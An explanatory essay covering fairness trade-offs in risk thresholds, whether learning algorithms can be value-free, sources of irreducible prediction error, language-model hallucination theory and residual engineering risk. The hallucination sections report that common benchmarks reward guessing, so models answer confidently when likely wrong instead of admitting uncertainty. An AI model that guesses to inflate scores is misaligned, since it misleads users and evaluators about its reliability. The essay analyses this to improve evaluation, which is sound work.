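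One proposal is to equalise the error rates and let the PPVs differ. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases where a flag leads to a harsher penalty, because otherwise the group with the higher base rate will generally receive harsher penalties, among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. A court could equalise the error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but it would then have to tell some defendants that they would have been below the threshold if they had belonged to another group.

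*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, 2018) warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect, and favours treating people with similar risks alike. In the X-ray queue, for example, if pneumonia is more common among patients over eighty, a single threshold will probably flag a larger share of the healthy patients in that group. The hospital could equalise the false positive rates by raising the threshold for patients over eighty, but it would then miss more of those who are ill.

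Under the cost rule, a threshold of 2% means that one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, and a threshold of 5% means that it is as bad as 19. If the hospital used 2% for younger patients and 5% for old ones, it would give less weight to a missed pneumonia in an old person. A single threshold avoids this. Different thresholds make sense only if the same error harms some groups more than others, for instance if wrongful detention does more damage in a neighbourhood where many people have already been jailed.

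A single threshold is not enough to make decisions fair either. The hospital could give every patient over eighty the average probability for that age group. Those scores would be calibrated but would not distinguish an ill 85-year-old from a healthy one. Corbett-Davies therefore considers calibration desirable but no guarantee of equitable decisions. Treating people with similar risks alike also requires good estimates of risk, which arrest records may not provide.

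*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that purely statistical criteria offer little guidance on which trade-offs are acceptable because they ignore context. It therefore also considers the incentives a program creates for members of each group. For example, if people in one group expect to be flagged whatever they do, the program gives them less reason to avoid offending.

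Which error is worse also depends on what happens to flagged people. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts use a different risk score to decide who gets help after a conviction, so a high score can bring a benefit. If Broward County had used COMPAS to offer places in drug treatment, the difference in false negative rates (48% for White defendants and 28% for Black defendants) would have been more troubling than the difference in false positive rates, because people wrongly rated low risk would have gone without help.

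## Whether a learning algorithm could be value-free in principle

Someone who thinks algorithms can be value-free might concede that choosing the data, the target and the threshold involves values. They could still argue that the step where a program draws a general rule from examples can depend on logic and evidence alone. Johnson tests this idea by asking whether even a superhuman engineer with no commercial pressures or selfish aims could build a value-free algorithm. She sets aside algorithms that run on invented data and affect nobody.

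### Data fit more than one rule

A person who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 might expect 8 next, because each number is double the one before, or 7, because the gaps grow by one. Both rules fit the numbers so far. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence is compatible with conclusions that contradict one another. More numbers would exclude some rules, but others would always remain. Similarly, many formulas could give the right answer for every labelled X-ray in a dataset but different answers for the next patient.

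A learner therefore needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Machine-learning researchers call these *inductive bias*, a term that doesn't imply unfairness. The most general one is that the future will resemble the past. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that nobody can justify this assumption without circular reasoning, since the obvious evidence for it is that the future has resembled the past so far. Johnson adds that the assumption does little to narrow the choice, since both 7 and 8, for instance, continue a pattern in the earlier numbers. Relying on the assumption may also be morally harmful, as Ratti argues in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (2026), because it can erode human agency.

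### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others made the need for assumptions precise in the *no-free-lunch theorems*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from the previous days whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Three days have 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method needs an answer for seven situations: one before the first bowl, two after one bowl and four after two, so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. The table shows how many wrong predictions three of them make. The two that depend on yesterday's bowl start by predicting "tasty".

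| History | Always "tasty" | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. The other 125 methods have the same distribution. Whatever a method predicts on a given morning, half of the histories that match the record so far continue with a tasty bowl and half do not.

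Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every history the same weight, which is the same as assuming that a fair coin determines each bowl. Earlier bowls then give no information about later ones, so the calculation rules out learning from the start. Suppose instead that the first bowl is equally likely to be good or bad, and each later one has a 90% chance of matching the day before. Predicting the same as yesterday then leads to 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 mistakes on average, and predicting the opposite leads to 2.3.

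The theorem does show that no method works well in every possible world, so using any method means betting on some kinds of world over others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this to cross-validation, the common practice of comparing models on data held back from training. It argues that researchers who favour this practice implicitly favour some possible patterns over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that cross-validation needs a set of candidate models as well as data, and that researchers can justify it relative to those candidates. Choosing the candidate with the *worst* results on the held-back data has no comparable justification.

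The theorem supports the claim that learners need assumptions, but it does not concern ethics or politics. Showing that those assumptions involve social values requires a separate argument.

### Whether epistemic and social values can be separated

Defenders of value-free inference propose choosing assumptions by epistemic standards alone. In 1977 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson's *demarcation argument* is that nobody can cleanly separate such standards from social ones. It builds on the work of Longino, who drew a rival list from feminist research on science. Her list includes novelty, applicability to human needs and ontological heterogeneity (allowing for different kinds of things instead of treating one kind as standard).

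Novelty conflicts with Kuhn's standard of consistency when consistency means agreement with accepted theories. Longino argues that if those theories have ignored women, choosing either standard has a political basis, because a researcher who wants to change this has a reason to favour novelty, while one who is content with it has a reason to favour consistency.

Johnson develops this into two claims. The first is that an engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one may have to justify that choice, probably by citing what the program is for and where people will use it. The second, which she calls constitutive, applies even if the engineer never thinks about society. A simple theory assumes few kinds of things, and in an unequal society researchers are likely to treat the privileged group as the standard kind.

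Johnson's example is the sleeping drug zolpidem, sold as Ambien. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. In 2013 the agency halved the dose for women because of concern that some still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. According to Johnson, researchers had treated male bodies as standard for simplicity, and women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should.

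The evidence is more disputed than this account suggests. *Making a 'sex-difference fact'* (Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues, 2023) traces the change to negotiations over Intermezzo, a zolpidem pill for people who wake in the middle of the night. In the manufacturer's driving test, 20 men and 20 women showed no clinically significant impairment four hours after a dose. Women cleared the drug more slowly than men in several studies, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for body weight. After the FDA had rejected the pill twice, the company proposed a lower dose for women, without running new studies, and won approval.

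*Zolpidem and Gender* reports that women cleared the drug 35% more slowly on average and that body weight did not explain the difference. But it finds no sign of impaired driving in either sex eight hours after a standard 10 mg dose. It concludes that the evidence does not support a lower dose for women, which might leave their insomnia undertreated.

The case is therefore weak evidence that simplicity is a political value. Even if women were taking too much, a critic could describe the mistake in purely epistemic terms, as a single dose that was simple but inaccurate for women. Social attitudes may explain why researchers overlooked women and not men, but accuracy would still be a good enough reason to correct the mistake. The case better illustrates how the FDA had to act on incomplete evidence, risking either drowsy drivers or untreated insomnia whichever dose it recommended.

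### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices made earlier in the research, such as which method to use and how to interpret unclear data.

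Johnson considers a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 70% would be inconvenient but acceptable if the program switches on office lights, whereas its engineers should demand near perfection if it prevents a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. More images could help them measure the program's accuracy, but they would still have to decide how much accuracy is enough.

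The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who denied in 1956 that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Karaca recounts Jeffrey's example of a doctor considering a polio vaccine for a child and a vet considering the same vaccine for a monkey. Both need to know whether it contains active virus. A small probability of contamination might be acceptable for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declared the vaccine virus-free would be making a decision that should differ between the two. Jeffrey was less confident about this division of labour than philosophers usually suggest, and Sterkenburg points out that he saw "great difficulties" in it.

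Under Jeffrey's proposal, the developers of the X-ray queue would supply the probability of pneumonia and the hospital would set the threshold, much as Autor and colleagues recommend.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% is also accepting a hypothesis, namely that 30% is the right figure. Jeffrey's defenders answer that a probability only expresses how confident someone is, and that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. This may be true of an ideal reasoner, but Daniel Steel objects that real scientists must accept data, background knowledge and a statistical model before they can calculate a probability, and any of these may be wrong.

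Eric Winsberg makes a similar point about climate modellers, who often have to choose between approximations that make different errors more likely. He thinks these choices reflect value judgments. Wendy Parker replies that Winsberg exaggerates how much social values influence the resulting estimates. Modellers can investigate part of this disagreement by changing an approximation and checking how much the estimated probabilities change.

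Johnson grants, for the sake of argument, that calculating a probability could be value-free. But she argues that most learning programs also classify new cases, and that people use them to automate decisions. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants, is a borderline case. Its developer's guide describes the score as the first of five steps and leaves interpretation and planning to court staff, so one could argue that only the court takes the inductive risk. But Johnson cites evidence that such scores influence judges' rulings. Douglas argues that scientists must consider how much weight others will give to their statements, and the same seems true of developers who know that judges will rely on a score.

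Karaca challenges Jeffrey's division at an earlier stage, during training. When developers penalise the two kinds of error differently, the penalties help determine the model's parameters. A cautious bank and a bold one would then get different models from the same loan records, and there would be no value-free model to give to both. This is true of classifiers trained this way, but developers can instead weight the errors after training. The argument therefore shows that social values shape many classifiers, but not that they must shape all of them.

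### Learning rules and assumptions about the subject

*Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the most detailed reply to the demarcation argument. It begins with the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between values that are causally related to a choice and values that provide reasons for it. Every useful learning program is trivially value-laden in the causal sense, because somebody wanted it and it affects people. The interesting question is whether values provide reasons for the design.

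Ward also distinguishes reasons that motivate from reasons that justify. In her example, a politician votes for better health benefits for elderly people because he owns a nursing-home company and will profit, but he can justify the vote by pointing to gaps in health care. Similarly, an engineer might choose a method to please an employer even though the choice has a good epistemic justification.

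Sterkenburg then divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and assumptions about the subject. A basic rule is *empirical risk minimisation*: from a set of candidate models, pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. If there are |H| candidates and n examples, one standard guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's true error rate will exceed that of the best candidate by at most

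ε = √(2 ln(2|H|/δ) / n)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, ε is 4.6 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and 5.9 points for a million. The guarantee requires independent examples from the same source as future cases, but it holds whatever pattern connects the inputs to the labels.

A smaller set of candidates gives a tighter guarantee, so here simplicity has a provable connection to accuracy. This is a problem for the claim that simplicity always needs a social justification. Theorists developed such results to understand accurate prediction, and Sterkenburg argues that engineers can rely on them in any social setting. But a small set is no use if all the candidates in it are bad, and someone still has to judge whether the conditions hold and how large an ε and δ to tolerate.

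Choosing good candidate hypotheses requires assumptions about the subject. The philosopher Ravit Dotan has argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that accuracy cannot decide between hypotheses without further assumptions, and that non-epistemic values are a natural source for them. Sterkenburg objects that knowledge of the subject can also supply these assumptions. He responds similarly to Johnson's suggestion that justification has to stop somewhere and that the decision to stop must be practical. Even if an assumption has no ultimate epistemic justification, it does not follow that a social value justifies it, and a social value that could do so would solve Hume's problem of induction.

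His main example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units, on digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. A stroke that helps identify a digit in one part of an image is likely to help in another part too, and a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. The engineers designed the network's connections to reflect these facts about shapes in order to make it more accurate.

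Other decisions had no single best answer by that standard. The engineers wanted to misclassify as few digits as possible, but their training method needed a loss that changes smoothly, so they used squared error. They also had to choose the parameters' starting values and the function that converts each unit's input into its output. Convenience influenced these decisions, and Sterkenburg concludes that some non-epistemic judgments are inevitable when people turn a theory into a working program.

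Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with moral and social values. This matters because Johnson's argument concerns only social and ethical values. He also admits that the learning step may be impossible to isolate in practice, since the choice of loss is partly a matter of defining the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, *Values in machine learning* (Sterkenburg 2024), he argued only that underdetermination does not establish that learning algorithms are value-laden. In the later version he keeps that criticism but accepts that values come in by other routes.

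Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, shows that even epistemic standards can require value judgments. Developers who want an efficient program can measure efficiency in hours, arithmetic operations or passes through the training data. If they want good predictions, they may have to weigh false positives against false negatives, so inductive risk can affect what counts as a good prediction.

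### What the superhuman engineer would still have to decide

Johnson's engineer would not have to use social values because of underdetermination alone. The engineer could choose a learning rule for its guarantees and base the other assumptions on knowledge of lungs and X-rays. But this knowledge might not settle every choice. Suppose two versions of the X-ray program are equally accurate overall, but one misses disease in more patients over eighty and the other misses it in more younger patients. The engineer could not choose between them on overall accuracy.

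The engineer could choose between the age groups by tossing a coin. In Ward's terms, no preference for either group would motivate that choice, but it would still affect people's health. If a patient's family asked why a coin toss was acceptable, the engineer would need a moral reason, for example that chance is fair when both groups have equally strong claims.

If the program also has to flag patients, somebody must set a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. Making the program more intelligent does not remove the need to decide this. If the engineer leaves the decision to the hospital, the hospital makes the value judgment. The case against value-free algorithms is therefore strongest for programs that act on uncertain predictions about people. As long as such a program can make mistakes that matter, its design or use depends on a judgment about how bad they are, even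 if nobody makes that judgment consciously.

The case that a learning algorithm cannot be value-free is weaker for a program that only reports probabilities. Its developers will usually make some choices that the evidence leaves open, but these may be matters of convenience and have little effect on the results. The claim that every epistemic reason is really a social one is the least convincing, because the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation holds regardless of anyone's politics.

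Some questions about a program are purely factual even when its design involves value judgments. Karaca argues that once people have chosen the test data and a measure of performance, measuring how well the predictions match the labels involves no social values. A hospital may decide that missing one case of pneumonia is as bad as 50 false alarms, but that decision does not change how many cases the program missed.

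## Why prediction error rarely reaches zero

The X-ray program could avoid both kinds of error only if its scores separated ill patients from healthy ones perfectly. Several things usually prevent this. The X-ray may not contain enough information, developers have a limited number of training examples, the model may be unable to express the right rule, some labels are wrong, and patients and X-ray machines change after training.

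### Inputs that do not settle the answer

Two patients can have almost identical X-rays even though only one of them has pneumonia. A program that uses only the X-rays has to give both patients the same diagnosis, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the probability that a patient is ill, given everything the program can see. The best available answer is the likelier one, which is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), the smaller of η and 1 − η. The average of this over all patients is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate any predictor can reach with the given inputs:

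Bayes error = E[min(η, 1 − η)]

Suppose the probability of illness, η, is 0.7 for half the patients and 0.05 for the other half. The best rule classifies everyone in the first half as ill, which is wrong for about 30% of them, and everyone in the second half as healthy, which is wrong for about 5%. Its overall error rate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%. More training data cannot lower this rate, because the rule already uses the true probabilities.

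Better inputs can lower the Bayes error. Suppose the hospital gives the first half a blood test. Based on the results, three-quarters of these patients have a 90% chance of pneumonia and a quarter have a 10% chance. The error rate in that half falls from 30% to 10%, and the overall rate falls to 7.5%. Nobody knows η exactly, so developers can't easily tell whether they have reached the limit. If a program is wrong 20% of the time, the Bayes error is at most 20% but could be far lower.

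The Bayes error also weights a miss and a false alarm equally. A hospital that considers a miss 53 times as bad would flag everyone in this example, since even a 5% chance of pneumonia is above its threshold of 1.9%. It would miss no cases but wrongly flag 62.5% of its patients.

A program can also decline to answer, which researchers call *abstention*. The share of cases it does answer is its *coverage*. If the X-ray program abstains on the half with η = 0.7, its error rate on the rest is 5%, but its coverage is only 50%. The patients without an answer include 93% of those with pneumonia, so a doctor still needs to examine them quickly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a 1970 rule that the best policy is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold based on the consequences of errors and abstentions.

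### Too few examples, the wrong kind of model, wrong labels

Most programs have an error rate above the Bayes error because their developers have to estimate the rule from examples. If an unusual form of pneumonia appears in one X-ray in 5,000, there is a 14% chance that a dataset of 10,000 images contains no example of it. A larger dataset would probably include it but would still lack rarer forms. For forms missing from the data, the program has to rely on its built-in assumptions, and no assumptions work well in every possible world (the no-free-lunch theorem).

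Some models would make errors even with unlimited data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose the model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability in each. If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

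A better model can remove this kind of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

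Wrong labels matter less if they are random. Suppose radiologists mislabel a random 10% of the X-rays. Patients with η = 0.7 then have a 66% chance of the label "pneumonia", and patients with η = 0.05 have a 14% chance. These chances are still on the same sides of 50%, so with enough data the program learns the same rule. But if the hospital tests that rule against labels with the same error rate, the rule will seem to be wrong 24% of the time instead of 17.5%.

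Systematic mistakes are more harmful. If the radiologists always overlook one faint form of pneumonia, the program learns to overlook it too, and a test using their labels will count those misses as correct. Language models similarly repeat false claims that are common in their training text.

### A world that changes after training

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use. A hospital may buy a new X-ray machine or start treating different patients. Sometimes only the frequency of a disease changes. In the example above, 37.5% of patients have pneumonia. Suppose the share falls to 10% after the winter, while X-rays of ill patients and of healthy patients look the same as before. The change in probability is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability of illness divided by the probability of health:

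new odds = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

For a patient with a score of 0.7, this gives odds of (0.7/0.3) × (0.111/0.6) = 0.43, or a probability of 30%. The program would still call such patients ill, and would now usually be wrong. If the hospital knows the new share of ill patients, it can correct the scores with the same formula. If a new machine has changed the images, the hospital needs new labelled examples.

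### When zero is possible

A program can add whole numbers without error, as long as the hardware works and the numbers fit in memory. The inputs determine the answer, and programmers can write the exact rule instead of estimating it from examples. Kalai and colleagues describe a question-answering system that never errs for the same reason. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to do arithmetic, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else.

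Proof checking makes zero error possible on much harder problems. A language model may produce many faulty proofs, but a checker such as Lean accepts only those in which every step follows from the rules. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) includes a Lean formalisation of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, among recent examples of AI progress. The checker can't guarantee that a model will find a proof, and people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

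A program can make errors even when its task is specified exactly. Decrypting a message without its key has one correct answer, but finding it may take more computation than anyone can carry out. A program that always gave an answer would then have to guess.

### A lower bound for language models

Language models sometimes produce *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods that they present as facts. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

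Their explanation starts with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even if everything in the collection is true. The proof compares producing statements with judging them. In their "Is-It-Valid" test, half the examples are valid statements from the source of the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if its probability of producing that statement is above a certain threshold. The result is

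err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test examples that the model misjudges.
- |V| is the number of valid plausible statements and |E| the number of erroneous ones. The threshold for accepting a statement is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the source of the training text.

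The factor of 2 comes from the test's equal mix of true and false statements. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model rejects true statements that make up, say, 30% of the source's text, it misjudges 15% of the test. If δ is zero, statements the model rejects also make up 30% of its own output. The true ones each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of that 30% must be false.

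A simple case is the birthday of a person the training data never mentioned. Suppose the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model classifies them all as errors. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, and err_iiv is 1/2. Because it classifies no date as valid, δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

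### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how common the items missing from a collection are, even when nobody can list them. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions will probably be about people the data never mentioned. A calibrated model will get nearly all of those wrong, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

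The full theorem subtracts some small terms. With N training examples and a *singleton rate* sr, the share of examples whose fact appears only once, it states that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.0%. The theorem also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is almost certainly no higher than 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible. The theorem assumes the facts are arbitrary, meaning no pattern links one person's birthday to another's.

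The theorem explains some mistakes better than others. Texts often mention the capitals of countries, and models rarely get them wrong. But texts also tend to mention published books and articles repeatedly, and models have still often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may be to blame for these errors. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026.

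*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns confirmed the predicted link between new facts in the training data and hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined an earlier version of the theorem, whose bound became useless for very large collections without a further assumption. They replaced calibration with a simpler property, *innovation*, which is the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. In their setting, a model that keeps innovating will almost certainly hallucinate, even if more data is added.

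That conclusion depends on assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can correctly add two numbers that nobody has added in print. Another branch of theory studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings in it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some collections of languages, an algorithm must keep making mistakes at a certain rate, while for others the task is impossible whatever error rate is allowed.

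### Why "I don't know" escapes the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. In the birthday example, "I don't know" now counts as a second valid response, so |V|/|E| is 2/364. The model accepts only this response and rejects the true date, so err_iiv is still 1/2. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, but the source of the training text always gives the date, so δ is also 1. The bound becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is slightly below zero, so it allows an error rate of zero.

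Pretraining works against this escape because its loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If δ is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together would reduce the loss, so training tends to bring δ close to zero. Developers can change this in later training stages. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies to a model fresh from pretraining and does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

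### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave for an answer with factual errors.

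*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table shows what the models' scores would be if one point were deducted for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 | 20.6 |
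| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score without a penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

Ordinary grading ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini scores far higher than o4-mini, but a model that never answered would score 0 and beat both.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

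p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. Some human exams already use the same penalties. The proposal is new mainly because it tells the model the rule and adds the rule to tests developers already care about, instead of creating separate hallucination tests.

Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake causes. A wrong guess about an acronym usually matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to work out the harm for every question. They argue that even an arbitrary target is fair if the question states it. A high score then shows that a model can adjust its answers to a target.

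One experiment tested the incentive by applying a simple method of reducing hallucinations to four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered every model's score (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who cared about the score would not have adopted it. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the method raised every model's score (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30). Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which means they answered too often when they were likely to be wrong.

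### Whether models follow a stated target

The scoring rule gives a model an incentive, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the rule does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of being right. The model also has to compare that chance with the target. The four leading models abstained more as the target rose, but Moon found almost no such response in an experiment with 12 versions of smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

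At a target of 75%, Moon's models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line to the prompt telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line included, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the target did. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, their decisions barely depended on the target.

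Developers can instead apply the target outside the model, by estimating the probability that each answer is right and withholding answers whose probability falls below the target. Raising the target then never increases the share of questions answered, but the method depends on good estimates. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a 75% target than offering the "I abstain" option, as expected from distribution shift.

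Models often have some information about their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its calibrated confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of a response, the models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average, even though their internal signals distinguished these from answerable ones better than chance. Parts of the network that promoted answering acted early, while parts that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Adding a small program that used the internal signals improved the decisions by 12.2 percentage points.

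Training a single model to follow any target has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier failures, which researchers blamed on noisy training or on the limited capacity of a single model. Stronger measures against hallucination can also make models refuse questions they could answer. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested three older OpenAI models with both an instruction to abstain and an automatic check. Hallucination rates fell from 30–50% to 0–4%, but two of the models then refused one of the ten answerable questions. The test had only 50 questions, so these percentages are rough.

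### Error rates of leading models in late 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Voss reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was unreleased at the time, had a rate of 4.2% in November 2026, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. It therefore answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrong (0.042 × 55%). On an earlier version of the benchmark, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 17%, for Grok 4.20. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

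Leading models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts in groups of four similar ones. One prompt, for example, asked for the number of coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but they got all four prompts in a group right only 85.8% of the time on average. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all four would be right 88.5% of the time, which is close to the observed average. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best result, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

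Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. The Bayes error on such questions should be close to zero, because the answer, such as how many mugs are steaming, is visible in the picture. These mistakes come from the models, so better models could remove most of them, but they still could not work out a stranger's birthday that nobody has written down.

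## Why an engineered system keeps some risk

Engineers can often remove a single hazard completely. If a chemical plant can run a reaction at low temperature and pressure, it doesn't need a vessel that might burst. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) calls this *inherently safe design* and contrasts it with keeping a hazard and trying to contain it.

Removing a hazard in this way works only as long as people maintain the change. In December 1984, toxic gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Nine months later, a similar accident at the company's West Virginia plant put about 135 people in hospital. The company promised to store only as much of the gas as production needed, but it soon went back to storing large quantities, according to *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011). In 2008, when the West Virginia plant had a later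 owner, an explosion there killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of the gas.

Removing one hazard leaves the others. A hospital could eliminate the danger of a bad ranking by switching off the program that ranks its X-rays, but patients with pneumonia would still have to wait.

### Where the remaining risk comes from

Builders usually make structures stronger than their calculations require. According to Hansson, the extra strength protects against higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error.

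Loads and materials vary, and the rare extremes matter most. Suppose a type of beam has an average strength of 100 units and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. Engineers might describe this variation with either of two common curves, the gamma or the lognormal.

| | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Beams weaker than 80 | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Beams weaker than 40 | about 1 in 21,000 | about 1 in 340,000 |

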